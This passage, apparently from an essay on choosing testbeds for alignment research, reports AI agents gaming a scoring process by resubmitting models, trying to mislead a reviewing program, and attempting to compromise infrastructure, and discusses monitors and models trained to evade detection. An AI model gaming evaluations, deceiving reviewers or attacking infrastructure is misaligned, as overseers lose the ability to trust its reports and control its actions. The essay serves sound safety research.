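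Bias experiments can also help people interpret incidents. METR inferred the agents' motives largely from their messages and written reasoning. Its main account is probably right, because it involves long plans, but the hiring results suggest that METR could have missed a smaller influence on the agents' choices.

However, a company can turn an incident into a repeatable experiment. OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the internal model because OpenAI has restricted access to it. They could try a similar test on a public model, but they would need very secure computers.

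Milder misbehavior is cheaper to collect. Anthropic's automated researchers cheated on 39 of their 1,601 methods, usually by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. One planned to copy a feature of a benchmark and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". These agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training. But attempts to mislead the reviewer were so rare that, at the same frequency, researchers would need about 20,000 methods to collect 100 of them.

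### Which testbed for which research

Bias remains the best testbed for tools meant to reveal what influenced a model's decision. Testing these tools requires many cases in which researchers know the influence and the model doesn't mention it. Hiring decisions provide such cases in models that weren't specially trained to produce them, as long as the model under test is still biased.

Researchers who want to find out whether training can remove a habit would do better to start with sycophancy than with bias. People rarely dispute that a model should answer a factual question correctly, but they do dispute what counts as fair hiring. Sycophancy could also directly spoil the alignment research that Carlsmith hopes AI systems will do. Bias would then be a good second test of whether the same training works on a different habit.

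Testing a lie detector requires statements that the model believes to be false, so researchers should use benchmarks of lying, preferably with beliefs they trained into the model. Bias is a poor substitute because a biased model may not be lying.

If a method has to work on a model that resists it, researchers need to test it on models trained to misbehave. They can reward such a model for defeating the method and still know what it is hiding, a combination that none of the other testbeds offers.

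Records of real incidents are most useful for work on monitoring and containing agents. They show which safeguards were missing and what agents do over several days when a task has no solution. They could also serve as a final check on monitors developed elsewhere. A monitor that fails to flag the July transcripts isn't ready for use, but passing this check doesn't establish how often it would miss other incidents, because the transcripts cover only one.
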